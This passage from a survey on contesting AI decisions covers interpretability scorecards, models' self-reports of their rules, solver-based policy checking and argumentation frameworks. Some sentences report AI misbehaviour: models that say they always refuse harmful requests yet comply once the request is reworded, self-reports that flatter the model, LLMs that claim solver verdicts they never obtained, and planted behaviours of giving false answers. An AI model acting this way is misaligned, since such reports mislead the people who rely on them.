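An LLM represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. J-Miner uses the Jacobian lens to estimate how the numbers at one layer usually affect the final layer, and therefore which words in the vocabulary they make more likely. It keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position in each of the last ten layers. Each word becomes a signal that is on if the word appears anywhere in this collection and off otherwise. J-Miner excludes words such as "spam" and "toxic" that name the task or its labels.

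It then drops signals that are on in fewer than 3% of texts and ranks the rest by how well they separate the classifier's verdicts. Suppose the signal "bad" is on in 60% of the texts the classifier labels negative and 10% of those it labels positive, a gap of 50 percentage points. A rule that predicts "negative" whenever the signal is on would match 60% of the negative verdicts and 90% of the positive ones, an average of 75%. In general, the best average for a single signal is 50% plus half the gap.

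J-Miner usually keeps the top 16 signals and combines them in a scorecard:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 if the signal is on and 0 if it is off, and the verdict is positive if the score is above zero. Logistic regression sets the weights and the constant b, as in RLIE, but it is trained on the classifier's verdicts instead of the true labels.

One tweet in the sentiment data reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The signals "bad", "worse" and "amazing" were on; the lens detected "amazing" at the word "soooo". With invented weights of 1.2 for "amazing", −2.0 for "bad" and −1.7 for "worse", and a constant of 0.3, the score would be 0.3 + 1.2 − 2.0 − 1.7 = −2.2, which is a negative verdict. The real scorecard gave −2.255, and the classifier also labeled the tweet negative.

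J-Miner can instead write a Boolean rule, which joins up to five conditions with AND and OR. The Boolean rule for sentiment gave a positive verdict only if "bad" and "worse" were off, so it did not classify this tweet as positive either. Boolean rules are shorter but slightly less faithful, with an average fidelity of 86.0% over six tasks compared with 88.8% for scorecards.

### How closely the rules match the classifier

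For comparison, Gao and colleagues built scorecards in the same way from words that appear in the text. The table shows the percentage of new texts on which each scorecard agreed with the classifier.

| Task | One signal | 16 signals | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8 | 84.3 | 62.3 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 95.3 | 78.7 |
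| Sentiment of film reviews | 76.0 | 89.5 | 69.8 |
| Toxicity of comments | 77.8 | 90.5 | 61.0 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 58.3 | 75.0 | 66.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 88.8 | 71.7 |

Always giving the classifier's most common verdict would match between 50.0% and 57.2% of its decisions, so a single signal helps a lot in predicting its decisions about spam but hardly at all for sarcasm. Adding signals helps with sarcasm, but even 64 match only 82.8% of decisions, and few people would want to read a scorecard that long. The method also worked on five other classifiers of up to about 4 billion parameters, with fidelities between 77.3% and 94.2% on four of the tasks. It did badly on a three-way hate speech task, where 16 signals matched 66.0% of decisions and literal words matched 65.3%.

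High fidelity is easy to achieve if the classifier and the rules are both usually right. The classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test texts, and the scorecards reproduced 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for the literal-word scorecards. The published figures imply that the scorecards agreed with the classifiers on about 90% of the texts the classifiers got right. The rules are therefore less reliable when the classifier is wrong, which is when people are most likely to appeal. If a classifier wrongly removed someone's comment as toxic, there is a substantial chance that the scorecard would rate it harmless and so give no reason for the removal.

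In a further test, Gao and colleagues kept the same signals but refitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's verdicts. This made little difference, as the new scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's mistakes. The result suggests that the match comes mostly from the signals, because a text that misleads the classifier also tends to activate the wrong signals inside it.

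The signals' names can also mislead. When a signal was on, its word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time. In one comment, "hate" was on because of the words "dark" and "shameless". Signals without a literal match gave a fidelity of 88.6% on their own, compared with 63.3% for literal matches alone. Someone who received the scorecard could correctly object that they never wrote "hate", but the signal does not measure whether that word appears in the text.

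Gao and colleagues also tested whether the words behind a signal matter to the classifier. They took the signal that contributed most to the score, deleted the words where the lens had detected it and checked whether the classifier's own score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did in 60.9% of cases on average, compared with 48.5% when they deleted the same number of random words. In the comment with "dark" and "shameless", deleting those two words changed the verdict from toxic to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" changed nothing. The difference from random deletion was clear on all six tasks, but in roughly four cases out of ten the scorecard's main reason still gave a wrong prediction or none. The test covered only 63% of the texts, because the others had no active signal or no suitable deletion.

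### Running the rules without the classifier

A scorecard that takes its signals from inside the classifier can't replace the classifier. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller network, the text reader, to predict from the text alone which of the 16 signals would be on. The scorecard stayed the same, but its average fidelity rose from 88.8% with the classifier's real signals to 91.1% with the predicted ones. A second text reader, trained on the classifier's verdicts as well as its signals, reached 93.3%.

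The readers achieved this despite predicting the signals poorly. The first got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts and the second for 17.1%, and on average they got about four wrong. The second reader matched verdicts better than the first even though it was worse at predicting the signals.

This is possible because the verdict depends only on the sign of the total score. Suppose the classifier calls a review negative and the real signals give a score of −2. If the reader wrongly turns on a signal with a weight of −1, the score becomes −3 and the verdict stays the same. Now suppose the real signals give +0.5, so the scorecard disagrees with the classifier. The same error lowers the score to −0.5, and the scorecard agrees with the classifier because of a false signal.

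The readers' errors mostly helped in this way. When the second reader changed a score, it moved the score towards the classifier's verdict 91.0% of the time. It corrected the scorecard's verdict on 8.3% of texts and made a correct verdict wrong on 3.9%, which accounts for the gain of 4.4 points. A small network that can't detect each signal separately probably predicts them from the general tone of the text, which also predicts the verdict. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the first reader missed "amazing" and turned on seven more negative signals, so the score fell from −2.255 to −8.782. The verdict was still correct, but the printed evidence was largely wrong as a description of the classifier.

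Gao and colleagues also trained the same small network to give the verdict directly, without signals or rules. It reached 92.8%, and its results did not differ significantly from the second reader's on any task, so using the readable scorecard did not significantly reduce fidelity. But the reader may in effect be deciding first and then expressing its decision as a set of signals. If an organisation replaced the classifier with the reader and scorecard, Rudin's objection to added explanations would no longer apply to the scorecard, since changing a weight would change real decisions, but it would still apply to any claim that the signals show how the old classifier decided.

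### Describing decisions and describing the computation

J-Miner's signals come from inside the classifier, but it selects them because they correlate with verdicts, so the scorecard does not necessarily describe the classifier's method. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that finding information inside a network does not show how the network uses it. They review mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithm the network uses. Its researchers change or remove a specific internal component and check whether the output changes as their account predicts. The deletion test changes the text instead, which can alter many signals at once, and Gao and colleagues accept that it does not isolate the effect of any one signal.

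Their own results also show that fidelity reveals little about mechanism. They tried two other ways of reading the inner layers and got different sets of signals, but the three methods had similar average fidelities on four tasks (89.9%, 90.8% and 91.7%). One method's scorecards matched the classifier at least as well but were much harder to read, because many of its signals were named after word fragments such as "erci" and "pekt", or after words in other scripts. The fidelity scores don't show which of these scorecards, if any, resembles what the classifier does.

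A rule that agrees with a model on every test example may still misdescribe how the model decides. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, give the example of a model that appears to check whether a text contains the word "lizard" but might really check for "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk". Nobody would notice the difference until a text contained "zyrpluk". *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a less contrived case, in which simplified versions of a network matched it well on familiar data but less well on new kinds of input.

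Many audits, however, don't require knowing how the model computes its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate for the model, used to answer a chosen set of questions, and measures its error on those questions. For example, the toxicity scorecard gives a positive weight to the signal "absolutely". An auditor who suspects that the classifier rates emphatic comments as more toxic can write pairs of comments that differ only in emphasis and run them through the classifier. The auditor then relies on the classifier's outputs as evidence, having used the scorecard to decide what to test.

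That reply seems right for common cues but weaker for rare ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave loan applicants with a minority religion a 3.7-point advantage. Rules that ignored religion would give both applications in a matched pair the same answer, so they would mispredict one of them whenever religion changed the model's decision. With a net effect of this size, the rules could still match the model on about 98% of applications. A short set of rules chosen for fidelity would probably leave religion out, although an auditor looking for discrimination would care about it most.

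### Asking the model to state its own rule

A simpler method would be to ask a model what rule it follows and test the answer like any other surrogate, by checking whether the stated rule predicts the model's decisions. Sherburn and colleagues did this with simple rules about short strings of words. For the three types of rule that each model followed best, GPT-3 stated 7% of the rules correctly and GPT-4 stated 72%. After they trained GPT-3 to follow ten types of rule with high accuracy, it stated none of them correctly.

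Newer models still have trouble with more complicated rules. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open-weight LLMs 100 or 200 labelled examples that fitted only one rule, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". The models often predicted new labels accurately but failed to state the whole rule. They tended to add irrelevant attributes and make the conditions too broad. Training the models to predict labels and state rules together greatly improved the stated rules without harming the predictions. A model that misstates the rule behind the labels might still be correctly describing the slightly different rule it uses, so the study is better evidence about whether models can learn rules than about whether they can describe the rules they use.

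In a small result from *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a frontier model received identical information in two separate calls and gave identical answers to the test cases, but the rules it stated disagreed on 450 possible inputs. Models can also state a rule without following it. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), models received examples in which the right answer depended on a cue, such as whether an object was on the left or right of a picture. The models often named the cue, but naming it barely changed their answers.

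The most encouraging evidence concerns scorecards. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each of whom weighed five attributes, such as the ceiling height and floor area of a flat. The weights were random and never appeared in the training data. They then used GPT-4o's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54. After they trained GPT-4o further on examples of correct reports, the correlation was 0.74 for people whose weights were not in those examples. It was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the choices, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. But a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the estimated weights unexplained,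 which is too much for an applicant who wants to know whether debt or income counted for more.

Plunkett and colleagues had taught GPT-4o the preferences it was reporting. Self-reports about ordinary behaviour look much less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between the models' answers and their real behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking the models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering.

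*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes instead that frontier models do have special access to how they will behave. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why such claims need strict controls. In two earlier experiments, models had appeared to report facts about their internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. For someone contesting a decision, whether the model's report is accurate matters more than whether it comes from special access.

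The policies a model states can also differ from its behavior. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their rules on 45 categories of harmful request, then compared the rules with the models' responses. Agreement ranged from 25% for Llama-3.3-70B to 80% for o4-mini, which gave no usable rule for 13 of the categories. In most mismatches, a model had said it would always refuse but then complied. Rewording explains much of this. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded ones, although the stated rule made no exception for rewording.

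An applicant may only want to know what would have to change for the decision to be different. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked LLMs to alter an input so that their verdict would change, and found that the verdict often did not change as the models had predicted. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the altered input has to go to the model in a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one. A lender could run this check before telling an applicant what to change.

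Extra training may make self-reports more useful. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built a small add-on that makes a trained model describe behaviour it has picked up, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they had planted and produced about half as many false reports as an earlier add-on. They could count the false reports because they knew what they had planted. A lender would have no such list for its own model, so it would have to check each reported behaviour against the model's decisions.

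## Written policies turned into logic that a solver can check

Airlines, insurers and tax authorities already have written rules, so nobody has to learn them from past cases or recover them from a trained model. The hard part is applying them correctly. A chatbot that answers questions about a refund policy may misread the policy and still give an answer that sounds confident. Instead, an LLM can translate the policy into logic for a solver to apply, and the main source of mistakes is then the translation.

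### Translating first, solving second

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind for logic puzzles. An LLM translates a puzzle's facts, rules and question into a formal language, and a solver suited to that type of puzzle computes the answer. If the solver can't run the formula, the LLM receives the formula, the solver's error message and some examples of common mistakes, and tries again.

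On puzzles that need up to five steps of deduction, GPT-4 was right 68.1% of the time when it wrote out its own reasoning and 79.7% when it translated the puzzles for a solver. On questions from the Law School Admission Test, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 43.0%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment also showed a limit that still applies, which is that error messages don't catch a translation that is grammatical but wrong. On a set of logic problems written by experts, repairs based on error messages increased the share of GPT-4's translations that the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%. Among the translations that ran, the share with the right answer fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. In one grammatical but wrong translation, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below".

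### From a refund policy to a set of rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon Web Services system that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. ARc translates the policy once, in advance, so people can review the translation before anyone relies on it.

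ARc splits the document into passages. For each passage, an LLM declares variables and writes rules that connect them, with a repair loop like the one in Logic-LM. ARc then merges variables from different passages if their descriptions have similar meanings, and combines all the rules. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

Human review is optional. A solver checks for rules that contradict each other. Reviewers can read each rule in logic or in structured English, which is produced by fixed templates rather than an LLM because an LLM might introduce mistakes. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect. If they find a fault, they describe it in ordinary language and an LLM rewrites the rule.

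Bayless and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later part lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The formal version had three true-or-false variables, *didFlightOperate*, *didPassengerTravel* and *isRefundEligible*. A fourth, *flightDisruptionReason*, took one value from a list. Two of the rules were:

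Rule 1: IF didFlightOperate AND NOT didPassengerTravel, THEN NOT isRefundEligible

Rule 2: IF flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING, THEN isRefundEligible

Each rule matches a passage in the policy, but the LLM had not recorded that the second is an exception to the first.

### Testing an answer against the rules

Suppose a customer writes that their flight operated but the airline denied them boarding, and the chatbot replies that they can have a refund. ARc sends this exchange to three LLMs. Each one separates the premises, which are the facts of the case, from the conclusion that the chatbot draws:

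Premises: didFlightOperate AND NOT didPassengerTravel AND flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING

Conclusion: isRefundEligible

A solver compares the three translations by meaning, so "NOT (A AND B)" and "(NOT A) OR (NOT B)" count as the same. The confidence score of a translated claim is the share of the three translations from which the claim follows. A translation that rules out the premises doesn't count, because anything would follow from it. If two LLMs translated the chatbot's conclusion as "eligible" and one as "not eligible", the scores would be 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc requires a score of 3/3. If the score is lower, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows a case in which two of the translations disagree.

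If the translations agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy. In this example, rule 1 makes the customer ineligible and rule 2 makes them eligible, so no set of values can satisfy both. ARc gave the verdict "Impossible" and returned the two rules. That tells the reviewers that their formal policy is faulty, and where. They could repair it by adding the missing condition:

Rule 1, repaired: IF didFlightOperate AND NOT didPassengerTravel AND NOT (flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING), THEN NOT isRefundEligible

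To check the chatbot's answer again, the solver assumes that the rules and premises are true and the conclusion is false. Rule 2 makes this combination impossible, so the conclusion must be true and the verdict is "Valid".

Suppose the chatbot refuses a second customer a refund because their flight operated and they did not travel. Those premises meet two conditions of the repaired rule 1 and leave the third open. The solver can construct one case in which nothing disrupted the journey and the customer is ineligible, and another in which the airline denied them boarding and they are eligible. The verdict is "Satisfiable", which means the answer may be true but does not follow from the facts given. The second case explains the verdict by identifying the condition that the chatbot overlooked and that the customer may be able to supply.

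If the chatbot instead promised a refund to a customer who had simply overslept, ARc would return the verdict "Invalid" and rule 1. The customer could seek a local correction by disputing any of the rule's three conditions, or a global one by arguing that the rule misstates the policy.

LLMs can use the same feedback to revise their answers, for instance by adding "unless the airline denied you boarding". On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that ARc classified as valid rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after three rounds of revision.

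### What the 99% figure measures

Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, tested ARc themselves. They started from ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made some answers wrong by dropping a condition, reversing the claim or merging conditions that contradict each other. This gave 349 valid answers and 173 that were not valid. The published counts are three times as large, presumably because they tested each answer three times. Nobody reviewed the formal policies in this test.

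Bayless and colleagues' headline result is that ARc has a soundness of 99.2%. They measure soundness as the share of all test answers that the checker did not wrongly approve, whereas the term ordinarily refers to how reliably the statements a checker approves are valid. ARc wrongly approved 13 of the 1,566 answers, but a checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. ARc approved only 176 answers, so 7.4% of its approvals were wrong, and it failed to confirm 884 of the 1,047 valid answers.

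The table compares ARc with several alternatives. An LLM judge reads the document and decides whether the answer is valid. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several responses from an LLM, and RefChecker checks the claims in an answer against the document.

| Method | Soundness as Amazon defines it | Approvals that were wrong | Valid answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 99.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
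| ARc, one translation | 98.6% | 6.2% | 31.7% |
| LLM judge, three verdicts agree | 98.3% | 7.9% | 29.0% |
| LLM judge with ARc's rules instead of the document, three verdicts agree | 98.9% | 6.5% | 24.7% |
| Logic-LM | 97.4% | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 95.0% | 9.5% | 71.3% |
| RefChecker | 84.4% | 21.1% | 87.6% |

ARc ranks first on Amazon's measure when it requires three translations to agree. Compared with using one translation, this reduced wrong approvals from 22 to 13 but also halved the total number of approvals, so a larger share of them were wrong. An LLM judge that read ARc's rules without using a solver did about as well as ARc with three translations and confirmed more of the valid answers, but ARc also produces a proof that somebody else can rerun. With so few wrong approvals, the small differences between these methods may be due to chance.

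ARc did better when LLMs had repeated chances to revise their answers. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the document. After up to ten revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one of them, and the panel of three LLM verdicts had approved answers to nine. Three other LLM-based checkers approved answers to all 14.

Bayless and colleagues argue that a cautious checker suits regulated industries, where a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong rejection. That is reasonable if somebody deals with the rejections, but that person has a lot of work when ARc leaves 84% of correct answers unconfirmed. Reviewing the policy helps. After several hours of work on the Ryanair rules, ARc approved 20 of 62 test statements, all correctly. Before that work, it had approved 13, two of them wrongly. The share of valid statements it confirmed rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. However, this was a single policy,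 and only about a third of the test statements were new to the process.

### Mistakes that repeated translations share

Comparing translations exposes a mistake only if the translations differ. All 13 wrong approvals passed the strictest comparison, so each mistake was either in all three translations or already in the formal policy.

Tax calculations show how often agreement is misleading. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 invented tax cases and nine lightly edited sections of US tax law. An LLM either calculated the tax directly or translated the relevant law and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. An answer counted as right only if correct to the nearest dollar. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

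| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, one program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, two programs agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, one program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two programs agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |

When o3 wrote one program, 17% of the answers given were wrong. When it wrote two programs that had to agree, 12% were still wrong. For GPT-5, the share fell from 20% to 14%. Two programs with unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong amount to the dollar, so both programs in such a pair probably contained the same misreading.

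Comparing translations by different LLMs should help find errors, but different LLMs can make the same mistake. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine LLMs translate ten provisions of EU law into logic, and used a solver to find every case on which two translations gave different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough concepts in common, about half differed on at least one case. One provision protects consumers from unfair terms that they had no chance to negotiate, and it counts terms drafted in advance as not negotiated. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both treated drafting in advance as the only way for a term to count as not negotiated. The solver could not detect this error because the two translations agreed. Vernie and Grabmair noticed it while examining a different point on which the models differed.

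Code can also run without errors and still be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four rules that an LLM from January 2024 turned into code. Three of the results seemed correct at first but were wrong. One, about a satellite and the International Space Station, used a distance function that returns zero for two points 400 kilometres apart if one is directly above the other. Newer models will make fewer such mistakes, but people will still need test cases to find them.

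A proof can also depend on a debatable reading of the text. In another example from Bayless and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can afford to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged this answer valid. With a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, admission costs $35.75. But ARc found a cheaper option, in which the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9. Using credit limits the discount to 25%, which raises the fee to $38.13 before tax, but the visitor spends only $32.13, or $35.34 with tax on that amount.

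This result assumes that the visitor pays tax only on what they spend. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which could also mean the full fee. If it does, and the other rules stay the same, the visit would cost $35.94 with credit and $35.75 without, and the chatbot would be right. The solver can prove either answer, depending on which formula it is given.

### Vague terms and missing exceptions

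Some policies use words that nobody can translate into logic without adding something. Suppose an airline promises to refund "reasonable expenses" after a cancellation. An LLM could create a true-or-false variable called *expensesAreReasonable*, but a person or another LLM would then have to decide its value in every case, and the proof wouldn't include their reasoning. Or the LLM could set a limit of €100, and the solver would give definite verdicts based on a number the airline never chose.

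*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives a real example from German hospitals, which normally need to perform a minimum number of certain procedures to be entitled to carry them out. Insurers' decisions also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites that fell below the minimum and were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%. A formula that checked only the number of procedures would have missed this change.

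Exceptions cause a different problem because they can be outside the main text. In the Ryanair policy, the exception for denied boarding was in the same document as the general rule, so reviewers could find it. Bae studied a Korean definition of small and medium-sized companies in which an important exception appears only in the addenda to the decree. New size limits took effect in 2015, but companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rules as code by hand and compared the results with what companies had reported about themselves. Without the exception, the code agreed with 83% to 86% of the reports for 2015 to 2017. After Bae added the exception and a related limit, it agreed with 89% to 90%.

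Contracts also rely on assumptions that nobody writes down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, worked with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Many readers would conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Logically, this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they moved 89 from "follows" or "conflicts" to "neither".

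The LLMs were also told to write any necessary assumptions into the logic, but they left out some and invented others. For a clause that required the parties to return materials on request, one translation added permissions and continuing obligations that had no basis in the clause.

### How often models mistranslate laws and contracts

People were writing laws as code long before LLMs could. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) traces the idea to TAXMAN, a 1977 program that reasoned about tax law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand started a government programme to do this in 2018, and the French tax administration has since coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. Catala places each line of code beside the legal text it implements, so lawyers can check one against the other. Experts wrote this code by hand, and LLMs could make the work much cheaper if their translations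 were accurate enough.

Wang and colleagues tested whether LLMs could determine if a statement followed from a contract clause, conflicted with it or did neither. When five LLMs translated the clause and the statement for a solver, the share of wrong results ranged from 25.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Claude was more accurate with the solver than when it answered directly (74.5% compared with 63.1%). DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3% with the solver, partly because almost a quarter of its code was still unusable after three repair attempts. The correct labels are also uncertain, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of them.

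Claude's accuracy was highest, at 83.0%, when it received the logic and had to report the solver's verdict itself. But the LLMs often reported verdicts that they had not obtained from a solver. All five answered that a statement followed or conflicted when a real run showed neither, at rates ranging from 15.3% to 52.5% of cases. A proof therefore requires running the solver independently of the LLM.

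For tax, who translated the law mattered most. GPT-5 gave 53 right answers and 13 wrong ones when it translated both the law and the case. It gave 86 right answers and 9 wrong ones when people had already translated the law and some similar cases. Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what mistakes would cost in overpaid tax and penalties, counting $270 for each case the system declined to answer. The estimated cost averaged $6,432 per case when o3 answered directly and $47 when it wrote programs. Wrong answers fell only from 44 to 15, so most of the saving came from avoiding very large errors.

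*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in the same tax law. This is a useful test for contestability, because a correction to a rule should affect later decisions. People had coded the rules, so the LLM only had to translate the facts of each case. On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5's accuracy without a solver fell from 98% to 73% when both the rules and the cases changed, but it stayed at 95% with a solver. GPT-5 may have memorized some of the original answers, since the dataset has been public for years. The new questions may also have been harder, because their false statements were wrong by only 1% to 5%. On questions that needed no calculation, GPT-5 did better without the solver, at 90% compared with 81%.

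Researchers have applied similar methods to insurance and benefits. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), LLMs write a student health plan's coverage rules as code with an expert's guidance, and the researchers run the code on test claims. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) concerns food benefits in California, where counties must send people a notice that gives the legal basis for each decision. The system checks whether the explanation in the notice is consistent with the eligibility rules. Someone refused benefits could use the check to show that the stated reason does not justify the refusal, even without knowing how the county made the decision.

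### When the law has more than one reading

Researchers usually grade laws translated into code against answers from someone who has read the same law. Bae shows how this can overstate the translation's accuracy. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given exactly the Korean provisions it needed, its code agreed with Bae's own reading 98.9% of the time but with the companies' reports only 89.0% of the time. Bae's handwritten code agreed with the reports about as often, at 89.1%.

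Some of the remaining 11% have causes other than mistakes in the code. Companies may misreport their status, and Bae's version omitted a requirement that companies be independent of larger groups, which seemed to explain about a third of the disagreements in a sample. Other disagreements come from an ambiguous sentence that may or may not allow companies a further three years of protected status after March 2018. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual reports, and in 130 of these the company reported the status it would have without the extra years. Bae found no court or ministry decision that settles the question, so a test that accepts only one reading would grade an LLM on an open point of law.

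The nine LLMs in Vernie and Grabmair's experiment split similarly over the EU's AI Act. The Act bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four LLMs exempted any use by law enforcement, while four others exempted it only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also disagree about this exception.

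A company can settle such questions about its own policy. Ryanair's policy offers possible refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify, but Ryanair can decide. The person who formalizes a contract or statute has no such authority. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the clause about confidential information, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

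## How arguments for and against become a decision

When two of the airline's rules conflicted, ARc could only return the verdict "Impossible", and people had to repair the rules. Argumentation systems are designed to handle conflict. They record which arguments oppose each other, then apply a fixed procedure to determine which arguments to accept or how strong each one is.

### Accepting arguments by repeated defence

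In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) proposed that a rational person accepts an argument only if they can defend it against every argument that attacks it. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which.

In his example, speakers from two countries at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the second's government because it does not recognise his own (argument 1). The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise hers either (argument 2). The first then calls the second's government a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it (argument 3). Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other, and argument 3 attacks argument 2.

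The grounded extension is the set of arguments that people can accept by repeated defence. For any set of arguments S, let F(S) contain every argument that S defends, meaning that some argument in S attacks each of its attackers. The calculation starts with the empty set and applies F until nothing changes:

F(∅) = {3}

F({3}) = {1, 3}

F({1, 3}) = {1, 3}

Nothing attacks argument 3, so it needs no defence and enters in the first round. Argument 1 enters in the second round because argument 3 attacks its only attacker, argument 2. Argument 2 never enters because nothing attacks argument 3. The first speaker therefore wins for now.

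Suppose the second speaker answers the charge of terrorism with an argument 4 that nobody rebuts. Argument 4 enters the grounded extension first and keeps argument 3 out. But it does not attack argument 1 or argument 2, so those two are deadlocked again and neither enters. Argument 4 removes the reason for blaming the second speaker's government without proving that the first speaker's government is to blame.

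Dung also discusses a puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. The two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung defines an alternative, the preferred extension, which includes as many arguments as possible while still defending them all. Nixon's case has two preferred extensions, one for each answer. The grounded extension is always unique, which is convenient for a computer that has to report one result, but that result may be that neither argument is accepted.

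None of these calculations depends on whether the second speaker's government really is a terrorist government. Dung deliberately ignores what is inside an argument, so the result is only as good as the arguments and attacks supplied.

### What support links and scores add

Dung's framework fits many everyday decisions badly. In the earlier example about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, nothing attacks the argument against the claim, so the grounded extension would include that argument and exclude the claim. The supporting argument would make no difference, because the framework has no support links. The claim would be excluded even if the LLM had almost no confidence in the argument against it.

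A QBAF adds support links and base scores. No link can be both an attack and a support. The claim or option being decided is also an argument, called the root, and its base score is called the root score. The gradual semantics gives a final strength to every argument, not only the root.

Freedman and colleagues use tree-shaped QBAFs, in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim at the root. An argument counts in favour of the claim if its path contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. An attack on an attacker therefore helps the claim, as in Dung's framework, but how much it helps depends on the scores.

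### How ArgLLMs label a claim true or false

Freedman and colleagues call their systems argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs. The LLM first receives the claim and an instruction to write one short argument for it, then a similar instruction to write one against it. It can return "N/A" if it has no convincing argument.

Next, the LLM receives each argument with the statement it supports or attacks, and gives a confidence from 0% to 100%, which becomes the argument's base score. The LLM is prompted to consider both whether the argument is true and how well it bears on the statement, and to prefer moderate scores when unsure. The root score is either fixed at 0.5 or estimated in the same way.

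A formula called DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced it in 2016 for complicated decisions in which information is incomplete and the people involved disagree. The formula first combines all the arguments on one side. If their strengths are v₁, v₂ and so on, the combined strength is:

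1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

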